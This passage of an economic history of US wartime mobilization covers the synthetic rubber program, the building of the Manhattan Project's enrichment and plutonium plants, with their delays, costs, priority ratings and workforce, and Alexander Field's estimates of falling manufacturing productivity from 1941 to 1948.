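| 1945 | 725,000–756,000 | 575,000 from both sources | |

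Alcohol supplied 82 percent of the butadiene in 1943, so the change of plan in May 1942 probably rescued output for 1943. The three largest petroleum plants did not open until 1944. By August 1944 the alcohol plants were running at almost twice their rated capacity. Solo calculates that 163,000 tons of additional capacity could have replaced the 415,500 tons that the government built for petroleum. Planners could not have known this in 1942, and it made some sense to try several processes, but they had given most of the program to the processes least tested at large scale.

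Synthetic rubber became plentiful in the first half of 1944, about 24 to 29 months after commitment. Its stocks more than doubled in those six months because factories could not use it all. Annual output peaked in 1945. Natural rubber remained scarce, and its stocks fell to 94,000 tons at the end of 1944.

The government spent about $700 million on 51 plants and $2 million a day to run them. Field puts the total for the plants and two years of operation at $2.16 billion, roughly the cost of the atomic bomb. NIST, the federal standards agency, also compares the program's cost to the bomb's.

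### A rapid success or an avoidable shortage

The United States built a synthetic rubber industry in about three years, although Baruch and his colleagues thought this would normally take a dozen. A plaque in Akron, Ohio, transcribed in the Historical Marker Database's *United States Synthetic Rubber Program 1939-1945*, celebrates the program as a triumph of cooperation, and the growth in output supports much of this. But the chemistry was already known, and most of the plants that started on time used the simpler process.

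The program also missed its most important deadline. Production of Buna S in 1943 was less than half of what the committee expected. It was also below 200,000 tons, the level at which the committee had predicted that supplies would run out. Supplies did not run out, partly because the government cut military allocations and exports. The Allies also put off invading France until 1944.

Field argues that the rubber shortage made an invasion in 1943 almost impossible. American consumption rose by 222,000 tons between 1943 and 1944, and he treats this increase as the extra rubber an invasion required. Using the entire end-of-1943 stockpile would still have left a gap of about 83,000 tons. The 222,000-ton figure probably overstates the military need, since the Baruch committee had planned to put 185,000 tons of Buna S into civilian car tires in 1944. Landing craft were also in short supply. In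 November 1945 the WPB's head of rubber programs said that a lack of rubber had not delayed any military operation. Field doubts this, and notes that in 1944 the Army had to strip tires from vehicles at home to send to Europe.

The burden on factories is easier to establish. Making products from mixtures of synthetic and natural rubber took up to a third more labor. From January to August 1944, a shortage of milling capacity limited how much rubber of any kind the country could use.

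Field makes a strong case that buying natural rubber earlier would have avoided most of this. He estimates that the government could have bought enough to replace all the wartime synthetic for $600 million, plus $180 million for storage. Buying an extra 1.34 million tons, more than the country imported in all of 1941, would probably have pushed the price above the 20 cents a pound he assumes. But even at 40 cents, the total would have been about $1.4 billion, well below the cost of the synthetic program. The comparison leaves out the value of the plants after the war. Stored rubber also lasts only three to five years, so the government would have had to time its purchases well.

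A domestic crop could have helped as well. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an Army major, recommended subsidizing 400,000 acres of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. Congress did not fund a large planting until March 1942, and the shrub takes four years to mature. Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026) goes too far in suggesting that following Eisenhower's advice would have made synthetic rubber unnecessary, since by Field's own estimate guayule would have replaced only about a third of it.

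Even the 100,000-ton program that Jones rejected in November 1940 could have produced about 150,000 tons by the end of 1943, roughly two-thirds of that year's shortfall, if its plants had opened in the 18 months Stettinius expected. But they would have depended on the same untested petroleum processes, so they might well have opened late.

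## The Manhattan Project's factories

The Manhattan Project, the secret American program to make an atomic bomb, had to build factories for processes that nobody had run outside a laboratory, whereas the synthetic rubber plants used chemistry that German and Soviet factories had already proved. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the project's spending through 1945 at $1.89 billion. About five-sixths went to the factory sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. People who now propose a government crash program for AI often cite the project as their model.

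### What the plants had to make

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so the Oak Ridge plants had to separate the two by their slight difference in weight.

The Y-12 plant used magnets to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. Workers fed electrically charged uranium atoms into vacuum tanks, where a magnetic field bent their paths into curves. The radius grows with the square root of the atom's weight, so the path of uranium-238 was about 0.6 percent wider than that of uranium-235 (√(238/235) ≈ 1.006). Collectors at the end of the path caught the two streams separately. Ninety-six tanks stood in an oval 122 feet long, which the staff called a racetrack.

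K-25 pumped a gas, uranium hexafluoride, against a metal barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Molecules containing uranium-235 move slightly faster, so a few more of them get through. The two kinds of molecule weigh 349 and 352 units, and one pass can therefore raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most √(352/349), or 1.0043. Going from 0.7 to 90 percent uranium-235 means multiplying that ratio by about 1,280. The number of passes, n, has to satisfy

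1.0043^n = 1,280

which gives n = ln(1,280) ÷ ln(1.0043), or about 1,670. No barrier was perfect, so a real plant needed more.

S-50, a late addition, held liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot pipe and a cold one, where the lighter molecules gathered near the hot surface and rose. By 1945 the three plants worked in sequence. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025), S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 to 0.9 percent, K-25 to about 20 percent and Y-12 to as much as 90 percent.

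Hanford made plutonium. Its reactors, then called piles, exposed uranium to neutrons, which turned some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Workers separated the plutonium from the used fuel by remote control because the fuel was dangerously radioactive. Each reactor's design required 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute.

| Plant | Commitment | Construction began | First output | Months from commitment |
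|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | December 1942 | February 1943 | February 1944 | 14 |
| K-25 | December 1942 | June 1943 | January 1945 | 25 |
| Hanford | December 1942 | March 1943 | February 1945 | 25 |
| S-50 | June 1944 | July 1944 | October 1944 | about 4 |

The commitment date for the first three is December 28, 1942, when President Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants. Gosling (2010) argues in *The Manhattan Project* that no single decision created the program and that its essential parts were in place when Roosevelt approved an earlier report on January 19, 1942. Counting from January would add 11 months, but nobody had yet chosen what to build.

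Production at the plants had no clear peak before the war ended. Electricity use at Oak Ridge was highest in August 1945, about 32 months after the government committed to building the plants, which suggests that production was still growing when Japan surrendered.

### Skipping the pilot plants

A chemical company would normally test a new process in a small pilot plant before building a factory, because faults are cheaper to fix at that scale. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders planned to do the same. They could not tell which of four methods would work best, so they recommended pursuing all of them: magnets, gas diffusion, the reactor and the centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it.

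That September the Army put General Leslie Groves in charge. Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, thought time was worth more than money. In October he gave the Chicago scientists a week to choose among several reactor designs, arguing that even a wrong decision was better than none. On November 12 a committee of Army, Navy and science officials canceled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and sent the other three methods straight to full-scale production.

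They had very little evidence that any of these would work. The group developing gas diffusion had not yet produced any uranium-235. On December 1 Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant. The first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago the next day, at a power of half a watt. DuPont had warned that producing plutonium in quantity by 1945 was possible only under the best circumstances, and that it thought the chances were low.

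The experts also kept changing their minds about which method was best. In mid-November the scientific committee ranked gas diffusion below the other two. Weeks later a review panel of one professor and three DuPont men ranked gas diffusion first and doubted that Y-12 could make enough uranium to matter. James Conant, the Harvard president who had just served on the Baruch rubber committee, disagreed. He argued that Y-12 could deliver some enriched uranium early, while K-25 had to be complete before it delivered any. By the summer of 1944 even the British, who had been the main supporters of gas diffusion, had given up on it. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from Y-12, with help from K-25 and S-50.

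If Groves had backed only the method that looked best in any given month, he might well have chosen badly. Planners in 1942 thought of the plants as alternatives, but none of the Oak Ridge plants could make enough material by itself in time, and Groves ended up using each one to supply the next. The heavy water plants, built in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, were the clearest example of a pure backup. They cost $27 million, or 1.4 percent of the total, and the project made little use of them.

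Plutonium was a partial exception to the rule against pilot plants. DuPont insisted on building a small reactor and separation plant at Oak Ridge, known as X-10, and broke ground in February 1943. The reactor started that November. X-10 was an imperfect model for Hanford, since it was cooled by air rather than water, and DuPont was already building at Hanford before X-10 had run. But it let the company test the chemical separation and train people.

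X-10 gives a rough idea of how much time pilot plants would have added. It took nine months to build, and engineers would have needed more time to run a pilot plant and redesign the full one. Y-12 lost about four months to faults that a pilot plant might have exposed. If a pilot for Y-12 had taken as long as X-10, skipping it saved at least several months but made the first months of production much more expensive and chaotic.

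### Where the plants still lost time

In January 1943 Groves stunned the Y-12 contractors by demanding the first racetrack by July 1. They began testing it in October. The vacuum tanks leaked, the magnets pulled the tanks out of line, welds failed, and inexperienced operators made mistakes. Worst of all, rust and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. On December 15 Groves shut the racetrack down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer for cleaning.

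The second racetrack started in mid-January 1944 and did not do much better than the first. By the end of February it had produced about 200 grams of uranium that was 12 percent uranium-235, or about 24 grams of uranium-235. Planners had expected 2,000 tanks to separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, one racetrack of 96 tanks should have produced almost 5 grams a day, or more than 200 grams in those six weeks. The first four racetracks did not run together until April, four months late. A second set of tanks, meant to finish the enrichment, opened in March and needed a complete redesign.

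K-25's main problem was the barrier, which had to resist a highly corrosive gas and have holes of the right size across an enormous area. Contractors started on the half-mile-long main building in September 1943, before anyone could make a barrier that worked. That summer Groves had decided to omit the most difficult upper part of the plant and enrich the uranium there to only about 50 percent uranium-235, which Y-12 would then enrich further. By the formula above, this cut the minimum number of passes from about 1,670 to about 1,160. In early 1944 he had the barrier factory in Decatur, Illinois, refitted to make a different kind of nickel barrier, and the first sections of K-25 began operating a year later.

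The barrier may get too much of the blame, because K-25 was also short of blowers to move the gas. Allis-Chalmers, which made the blowers, was already far behind in July 1943 and was still behind a year later, according to a history of the priorities program by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the project. In August 1944 the WPB ordered about 300 machinists moved from the company's main plant to the blower factory and set a schedule for the remaining 4,880 blowers that ran until March 1945. Even with a perfect barrier, K-25 could hardly have been complete in 1944.

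Groves could probably have started S-50 sooner. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing its method for the Navy since 1941, but Roosevelt had told the Army to keep the Navy out of the bomb project. Reviewers in early 1943 thought the method worth expanding but no substitute for gas diffusion. Groves did not look at it again until April 1944, when Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to him about Abelson's work. Groves then gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, about 21 times as many as Abelson's plant in Philadelphia. Gosling counts the 90 days from September 27, but the contractor began work that summer and had some columns running by mid-September. The plant went up quickly because the Navy had already tested the columns and the nearly finished K-25 power station could supply the steam. It cost $16 million, less than 1 percent of the project's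 total cost.

Hanford's worst unexpected problem appeared after the plant was built. Workers began loading uranium into the first reactor on September 13, 1944. Soon after the reactor started, its power fell steadily until the chain reaction stopped, then began to recover some hours later. The physicists traced this to xenon-135, a gas formed in the reactor that absorbs neutrons and decays within hours. X-10 ran at too low a power to reveal the problem. DuPont's engineers had distrusted the physicists' calculations and built the reactor with about 2,000 fuel tubes instead of the 1,500 in the design. Filling the extra tubes with uranium overcame the xenon's effect. Without them, DuPont might have had to rebuild the reactor. According to the National Academies, the reactor reached full operation in February 1945.

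DuPont's caution had added work to the reactor, and the scientists had complained about it. It saved far more time than it cost.

### What the plants cost

The figures below come from Wellerstein, who took the division between building and running costs from the project's official history. That history does not define the two categories, so the division is approximate.

| | Building and equipment | Running costs | Total through 1945 |
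|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 | $458 million | $54 million | $512 million |
| Y-12 | $301 million | $177 million | $478 million |
| Hanford | $340 million | $50 million | $390 million |
| S-50 | $11 million | $5 million | $16 million |
| Whole project | $1,382 million | $508 million | $1,890 million |

Y-12 cost much more to run than the other plants because it used a large amount of electricity and needed thousands of operators to watch its tanks.

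The early estimates were far too low. In mid-1942 officials proposed a budget of roughly $90 million for the following year. The report that Roosevelt approved that December itemized $500 million, a little over a quarter of what the government spent on the project by the end of 1945. Monthly figures reproduced below the post *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013) show that cumulative spending passed $500 million in March 1944. By then Y-12 had produced its first few grams and K-25 still had no working barrier. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million that August.

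Part of the increase paid for a bigger program. In the second half of 1942 physicists doubled their estimate of how much material a bomb needed, and in July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that it might take three times as much as they had thought. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12. Oak Ridge was first planned as a town of 13,000 people, and its population reached 75,000. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the remaining increase came from repairs and redesigns that pilot plants could have avoided.

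The time estimate was much more accurate than the cost estimate. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime science office, wrote in December 1942 that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The Army tested one on July 16, 1945, and dropped the first on Japan on August 6, a little over 31 months after Roosevelt's approval. The project ran only weeks behind its forecast but spent almost four times the itemized amount, roughly what one would expect from a manager more willing to overspend than to fall behind schedule.

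### Ratings and special orders

For most of the war the project had an ordinary-looking place in the national system that ranked orders for scarce goods.

| Date | Authority |
|---|---|
| July 1942 | The project gets an AA-3 rating, like other war construction |
| September 26, 1942 | The Manhattan District may issue AAA ratings, the highest grade, for particular items |
| March 22, 1943 | The project's rating rises to AA-2X |
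| July 1, 1944 | The rating rises to AA-1 |

Officials chose the AA-3 priority rating partly to avoid attention and partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved higher ratings for programs such as landing craft, aircraft, rubber and aviation gasoline. Later increases in the project's rating mainly kept it from falling behind, because other construction programs received increases too.

The Manhattan District got equipment sooner because it could issue AAA ratings. Early in 1943 it needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 percent of the company's orders already had AA-1 ratings. An AAA rating moved the District's order ahead of them. Other agencies had to justify each AAA request in detail to the WPB. The District could not explain its requests without revealing secrets, so a single liaison officer in Washington approved them and reported each one within 24 hours.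 According to the Manhattan District, no other agency had this authority. By March 1946 the District had issued AAA certificates for more than $77 million of goods, equal to about 4 percent of the project's spending.

When a priority rating was not enough, the District asked the WPB to order a particular manufacturer to change its schedule. The District obtained more of these orders than any other user, including about 1,200 of the strongest kind issued to steel mills and foundries.

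The District also looked for existing equipment and materials to avoid waiting for factories to make them. In early 1944 Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The liaison office heard that the Navy was canceling aircraft contracts at the Brewster plant on Long Island. It stationed an officer there so that nobody else could remove the tools, had Army trucks waiting, and got all 70. Over the whole project the District acquired about 4,000 used tools and 5,000 new ones. Buyers once assembled 80,000 pounds of stainless steel by buying two to four pieces at a time from different warehouses.

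These privileges made planning worse. Contractors knew the District would get them whatever they asked for, so they ordered late, and late orders needed special treatment. At Thordarson Electric in Chicago, more than 100 of the project's orders had AAA ratings in the spring of 1944, and each contractor told the company its own orders were the most important. The District had recreated, inside its own program, the confusion that had ruined the national rating system in 1942. It ended the confusion at Thordarson by scheduling almost all of the company's output itself for about a year.

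The Manhattan Project still faced shortages despite its top priority. Gosling reports that in 1943 a lack of electronic tubes, generators and regulators was the most serious threat to Groves's deadline for Y-12.

### Silver, land and power

The magnets at Y-12 needed thousands of tons of copper for their coils, and the Army needed the same copper for shells. Silver also conducts electricity well, and the U.S. Treasury had a lot of it in storage. The Manhattan District first asked to borrow about 6,000 tons, then raised the amount to about 14,700 as the plant grew. Manufacturers made the silver into strips and wound it around the magnets. A few other war plants had borrowed silver, but only in small amounts. Nobody was using the Treasury's silver for production, so Y-12 could borrow it without taking metal from other weapons.

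Land held up the project only briefly. In the summer of 1942 scientists wanted the Army to buy the Tennessee site at once, but Colonel James Marshall, who ran the project before Groves, delayed the purchase for further study. Groves moved to acquire the site within two days of taking command. It covered 59,000 acres, and its roughly 3,000 residents left within weeks. At Hanford the government took 586 square miles, about half the area of Rhode Island. Officers and DuPont engineers had set out on December 16, 1942, to find a site, and construction began the following March.

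Planners chose Oak Ridge and Hanford largely for their electricity. Oak Ridge could draw on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), and Hanford on the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams on the Columbia River. The government had started building these public power systems in the 1930s to provide work and develop poor regions, so the project did not have to wait for new dams.

In August 1945, its busiest month, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 0.9 percent of the roughly 22.7 billion that the United States generated in an average month. Reed gives the Oak Ridge figure in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, based on power records. The common claim that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of the country's electricity, which Gosling repeats, is wrong. Reed suspects that it confused the nation's capacity with that of the TVA. The lines at Oak Ridge could carry 310 megawatts, about an eighth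 of the TVA's 2,507 megawatts.

An eighth of a regional system was a heavy demand, but the TVA's generating capacity grew faster than Oak Ridge's demand for power. The TVA had 1,493 megawatts in November 1942 and added 1,014 by August 1945, more than three times the most that Oak Ridge could draw. K-25 also had its own steam power station, partly to protect it from interruptions.

Even a short power failure at Hanford could have been disastrous. In September 1944 the War Production Board ordered the Bonneville Power Administration to supply the plant before any other customer in an emergency, regardless of its contracts. No such emergency arose.

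### Hiring and losing workers

Employment on the project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. To reach and hold that level, its contractors made about 610,000 hires and recorded about 560,000 departures by December 1946. Some people took more than one job on the project, so the number of individuals was lower. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of the hires came before the end of the war.

Many people left because their work was done. Construction employment fell from about 90,000 in April 1944 to 3,003 at the end of 1946, and employment in operations and research fell from about 69,000 in May 1945 to about 38,000. Together, these declines total roughly 118,000 jobs, or a fifth of all departures. The true share must be higher, because one trade often finished as another arrived, and total employment would not show those departures. Excavation crews, for example, could leave a site before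 most of the electricians came.

Even so, most of the workers who left probably had to be replaced. On average, 20 percent of construction workers at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge left each month. At 20 percent, a contractor with 10,000 workers must hire 2,000 people a month to stay the same size. By Ford's own figures, Willow Run lost about 4 percent of its workers a month. Turnover among workers operating the Oak Ridge plants was lower than among those building them, averaging 6.6 percent.

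At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one whom managers dismissed, and most dismissals were for chronic absence.

| Reason | Share of resignations |
|---|---|
| Illness | 26% |
| Moving elsewhere | 19% |
| Another job | 14% |
| Working conditions | 13% |
| Illness in the family | 13% |
| Living conditions | 7% |
| Military service | 6% |
| Wages | 2% |

These answers probably understate the importance of pay. On August 1, 1943, DuPont cut the working week at Hanford from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice. Workers lost a lot of overtime, and resignations rose sharply among electricians, steamfitters and other trades the project most needed to keep. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week. Turnover fell and recruiting improved, according to the Manhattan District's personnel history, which concluded that more take-home pay often helped more than interviews or recruiting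 drives.

Poor living conditions also mattered. Both sites were remote, and workers could not be told what they were building. Hanford's construction camp had barbed wire and separated men from women, including some married couples. Robert Bubenzer, a production supervisor there, recalled that it was "almost like being in prison". Oak Ridge's population outgrew each housing plan. About 15,000 people lived in a separate camp beside K-25, and half of that site's workers still had to commute. The roughly 7,000 Black workers at Oak Ridge lived and worked under segregation.

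From August 1943 the contractors interviewed workers who wanted to quit and tried to talk them out of it or find them other work on the site. If a worker left a job where he was still needed, the certificate he needed to take another could be withheld for 60 days. The District also tried to make the sites more like ordinary towns. It provided movie houses, bowling alleys, nursery schools and subsidized buses, and persuaded nearby shops to open at night so that workers did not have to take a day off to shop. Turnover stayed high, and there are no figures on how much higher it would have been without these measures.

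The project lost very little time to strikes by comparison. Construction workers stopped work 51 times by the end of 1946, and the stoppages took up a tenth of 1 percent of total working time.

The project could keep growing because it had first call on new recruits. When Oak Ridge ran short of laborers in mid-1943, government employment offices in six southern states agreed to send every suitable applicant to the project before offering any other job. The offices could also release men from nonessential work even if their employers objected. Officials then extended the arrangement nationwide for Hanford. In a typical month in late 1943, paid recruiters who traveled between employment offices made about seven-eighths of Hanford's hires, and the offices' own staff, who had other duties, made the rest.

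Recruiting skilled workers took stronger measures. By June 1944 the two sites were short 2,500 electricians. The War Department and the electricians' union arranged for other employers to lend theirs for 90 days, and the project had enough electricians within two months. Later that year Los Alamos needed 190 more machinists and toolmakers. Teams made up of an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent found them in a month, taking some from other urgent war work over their employers' protests.

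### Priority for a small program

The Manhattan Project was enormous for a single weapon, but it used a small part of the country's resources. The physicist Niels Bohr exaggerated when he told a colleague that the bomb could not have been built "without turning the whole country into a factory".

| | Project's use | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|
| Money, through 1945 | $1.89 billion | about 0.7% of the cost of the war |
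| Workers, June 1944 | 125,310 | 0.2% of the labor force |
| Electricity at Oak Ridge, August 1945 | 200 million kWh | 0.9% of generation |
| AAA ratings, October 1944–February 1945 | $9 million | 41% of all those issued |

The first three rows help explain the last. The government could give one program two-fifths of its most powerful ratings because that program bought so little of the country's total output. If the project had been ten times as large, it would have needed 25,000 electricians instead of 2,500, and 147,000 tons of silver. Its orders would have displaced whole ship or aircraft programs, and the generals and admirals in charge of them would have resisted. In 1942, the Army as a whole demanded more than the country could make and had to accept less.

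National shares also don't show how much the project took from particular industries. In the summer of 1944 it reserved about 95 percent of the alloy-steel machining at Duriron, an Ohio valve maker that also supplied aviation gasoline and ammunition plants. The project's orders for bellows, a flexible metal part, tied up the entire industry, including the Fulton Sylphon company in Knoxville. The District tried to limit the damage by making its officers order earlier and by helping suppliers expand, and some of the new capacity later helped other programs. Neither the District nor the WPB seems to have added up what those programs lost.

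The project's priority for resources helped least where nobody yet knew what to build. Groves could move 300 machinists within days, but he could not obtain a barrier that no laboratory had managed to make. From the end of 1943, the longest delays at Oak Ridge came mostly from faults in new equipment, many of which the engineers could find only by switching it on.

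## Productivity and output lost across the economy

Liberty ships, B-17s and B-24s all took far fewer hours to build as the war went on. Yet Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing fell 1.4 percent a year over that period, after rising about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. He puts the fall at 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, the main war years. If he is right, the country got its weapons quickly in part by using labor and equipment less efficiently than before.

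### Why cheaper products did not make industry more productive

Invented numbers can illustrate Field's example of the switch from B-24 to B-29 bombers. Suppose a plant has 200,000 hours of labor a month. It cuts the labor in each B-24 from 40,000 hours to 20,000, so its output rises from five a month to ten. It then stops production for three months to retool. The first B-29s take 100,000 hours each and later ones 50,000, so output starts at two a month and rises to four.

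Hours per aircraft fall throughout both production runs. But if one B-29 is worth two B-24s, the plant ends up making the equivalent of eight B-24s a month, fewer than before the switch, and it has also lost three months of production. If one B-29 is worth three, the plant ends up with the equivalent of twelve B-24s a month.

Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, compares the war to Ford's change from the Model T to the Model A in 1927. Ford's output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927, but by February 1929 it had sold a million Model As. During the war, much of American industry changed products at about the same time. Transport equipment other than cars, including ships and aircraft, made up 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7 percent in 1944 and 2.7 percent in 1948.

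In a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, Field blames most of the drop in 1942 on this change of products, along with shortages and hoarding. Workers and managers made up some of the loss in 1943 as they gained experience. Productivity fell again in 1944, when many plants switched to newer weapons, and in 1945, when the government canceled its orders.

### How Field built the estimates

Field measured output as income earned in manufacturing, adjusted for inflation using the prices of similar consumer goods. He measured labor by the number of full-time workers and their weekly hours. His first version, in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018), counted only privately owned capital. He later added government-owned plants.

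| Manufacturing, growth per year | 1929–41 | 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.43% | 1.98% |
| Labor | 1.22% | 1.94% |
| Output per hour of labor | 3.22% | 0.04% |
| Private capital | 1.11% | 3.90% |
| TFP, counting private capital only | 3.25% | −0.55% |
| TFP, counting government plants too | 3.05% | −1.40% |

With government plants included, capital grew 6.75 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. With Field's weights for labor and capital, the last figure is

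1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 6.75) = −1.40

More than half of the decline therefore comes from counting government plants, which Field values at cost even though many had little use after the war. Manufacturers scrapped most of their single-purpose machine tools, and by mid-1946 the government held $14.4 billion of surplus property of all kinds. If a plant was idle or unsuitable in 1948, counting it at full value makes the remaining factories look less productive than they were. Productivity in working factories may thus have fallen by closer to half a percent a year. Even so, output per hour hardly grew in seven years, although each worker had more equipment.

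Field chose 1941 and 1948 because factories in both years mainly made civilian goods. But unemployment was still 9.9 percent in 1941, and productivity usually rises as an economy returns to full employment. Correcting for this would raise the productivity figure for 1941 and so make the later decline larger.

The estimate also depends on Field's unproven assumption that, without the war, manufacturing TFP would have kept growing about as fast as in the 1930s. Its growth had already slowed from 5.1 percent a year in the 1920s to about 3 percent in the 1930s, and it averaged only 1.5 percent from 1949 to 1973, so some of the slowdown might have happened without the war.

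### The price of munitions

Field's annual rates imply that total factor productivity was about 10 percent below its 1941 level in 1944 and nearly a fifth below it in 1945. These wartime estimates are less certain because, by 1944, about 40 percent of manufacturing went into munitions, which had no market price. Field still used consumer prices to adjust their value for inflation, since he thought the alternatives might be worse.

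By a rough calculation, the whole decline since 1941 disappears if factories made about 30 percent more munitions in 1944 than Field's method implies. An error of that size is possible. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz estimated that prices in general rose 37 percent between 1941 and 1944, while Commerce Department economists assumed during the war that munitions prices stayed flat.

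The department lacked data, so that assumption was a guess. A later government index shows munitions prices falling, but Field doubts that this is conclusive, because prices may have jumped whenever a new model replaced an old one. The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production is no better for this purpose, because by 1944 more than half of it was based on hours worked, which officials had adjusted upward for the productivity growth they expected.

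The same problem affects estimates of total national output. Higgs (1992), in *Wartime Prosperity?*, compares several of them. In this table, output in 1939 equals 100.

| Year | Commerce Department | Kuznets | Higgs, without military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 127 | 122 | 119 |
| 1943 | 178 | 133 | 102 |
| 1944 | 193 | 136 | 105 |
| 1946 | 153 | 151 | 145 |
| 1948 | 155 | 156 | 152 |

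The Commerce Department's figures show output growing 52 percent between 1941 and 1944, while Simon Kuznets's show only 11 percent. Kuznets reduced the value of some weapons because he thought they were overpriced. He also left out soldiers' pay and upkeep, so prices explain only part of the gap. The physical counts of ships and aircraft are much more reliable than either estimate.

### Gordon's case and the 2025 symposium

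The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the war made the economy permanently more productive. He estimated that total factor productivity (TFP) across the economy grew about 1.8 percent a year in the 1930s and 3.4 percent in the 1940s. He wrote that firms under pressure found better ways to work, and that these lasted because "people do not forget".

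Field mainly objects that Gordon measured from 1940, when unemployment was still close to 15 percent, so some of the growth after that was ordinary recovery from the Depression. Field measures between years of fuller employment and estimates growth for the whole economy at 2.80 percent a year for 1929–41 and 2.63 percent for 1941–48. After he corrects for the unemployment remaining in 1941, the figures become 3.29 and 1.80 percent.

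Field is right that 1940 is a poor starting point. But without the correction for slack in 1941, productivity growth is nearly the same in his two periods, so his claim that it slowed across the whole economy depends on how much slack was left that year. His evidence for a slowdown in manufacturing is stronger.

The fall in manufacturing productivity also did not spread to most other industries. TFP in wholesale and retail trade grew 3.3 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, though shops and warehouses had less capital at the end than at the start. Productivity also rose in railroads and utilities. Field calls this "learning by doing without", because these industries had to manage with few new buildings and machines while war plants received most of what the country could build.

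Field replies that much of the knowledge people retained applied only to particular products. Once the government stopped ordering Liberty ships, few people needed to know how to build one in a month. Some of the wartime investment did last, including the aluminum and synthetic rubber plants and two oil pipelines from Texas to the East Coast.

Most contributors to a 2025 symposium on Field's book accepted his main argument but raised questions about measurement and wider effects. According to Field's reply, Peter Meyer of the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that wartime recruits may have been less skilled. If so, their hours would overstate labor input, and some of the fall in TFP would reflect the workers' lower skill rather than how well factories ran. Field did not adjust for this, but he answered that women were often better at small-parts assembly and that experienced men had lost some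 of their advantage because so many products were new. The objection matters less for 1948 because many of the wartime workers had left by then.

Meyer also distinguished the value of a machine from the service it provides each year. Field thinks his figures understate the growth in those services because much of the new equipment was short-lived.

Rockoff suggested that success in the war gave engineers and managers more confidence to try new things. His father, a rubber chemist who advised the WPB, filed more successful patents after the war than before it. Rockoff found no sign that particular wartime discoveries led to these patents, and thought the growth of his father's company was the more likely cause.

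The symposium's introduction, *Economics of the Second World War*, proposes testing Field's finding on other countries and predicts similar results. Some evidence supports this. Field says that Vincent Geloso, another contributor, found similar evidence in Canada. A 1946 government study found that American factories produced less per hour in 1919 than in 1914. Research on the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era military buildups also found that manufacturing productivity fell in the first years after each surge in spending.

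### When the slack ran out

In *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41*, Gordon and Krenn (2014) estimated how much output the economy could normally produce by drawing a line of steady growth through several years of fairly full employment between 1913 and 1954. Actual output was 22 percent below the line in early 1939 and reached it a few weeks before Pearl Harbor. Field says the economy moved from surplus to shortage in 1942.

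Gordon and Krenn have good evidence that metals and tools ran short earlier. Steel mills used 82 percent of their capacity in 1940 and 97 percent in 1941, about as much as in any later year of the war. By May 1941 aluminum was scarce, and the government had announced a 20 percent cut in car production. A firm in Springfield, Vermont, made 5 percent of the country's machine tools, and customers worried about their orders filled both local hotels.

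Spending data show that military orders began to displace civilian ones in the last quarter of 1941. Between the second quarter of 1940 and the third quarter of 1941, private spending rose from 70.8 to 76.4 percent of what the economy could normally produce, even as government spending climbed. In the next quarter, government spending jumped again and private spending slipped to 74.9 percent.

Workers were still plentiful in 1941, when unemployment was 9.9 percent, or 6.0 percent if people in government relief jobs count as employed. Field's date of 1942 therefore fits the economy as a whole, while Gordon and Krenn's fits metals and machinery. No single date works for every input, since labor became the main shortage only later in the war. Gordon and Krenn's estimate that the economy was near its normal capacity in late 1941 also supports Field over Gordon's own book, because it makes 1941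 a better starting point than 1940. But it also suggests that Field's correction for unemployment may be too large.

Output kept growing after the economy reached normal capacity, since people could work longer hours and more of them could take jobs. Between 1940 and 1944 unemployment fell by 7.45 million and the armed forces grew by 10.9 million. The civilian labor force stayed between 54 and 56 million, so the number of people in civilian jobs or uniform rose by roughly 17 million. Formerly unemployed people could account for only about two-fifths of that increase, or a little under a third if relief jobs count as work. The rest came from population growth and from students, women at home and retired people who took jobs.

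The average manufacturing workweek also lengthened from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 in 1944, which added as much labor as hiring about 19 percent more workers.

The share of output growth that came from slack again depends on the price used for munitions. Of the increase in output between 1939 and 1944, 29 percent had come by 1941 according to the Commerce Department's figures, and 61 percent according to Kuznets's. These percentages are only a rough guide to the contribution of slack, because new plants had already added some output by 1941 and some workers were still idle after that year.

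### What civilians gave up

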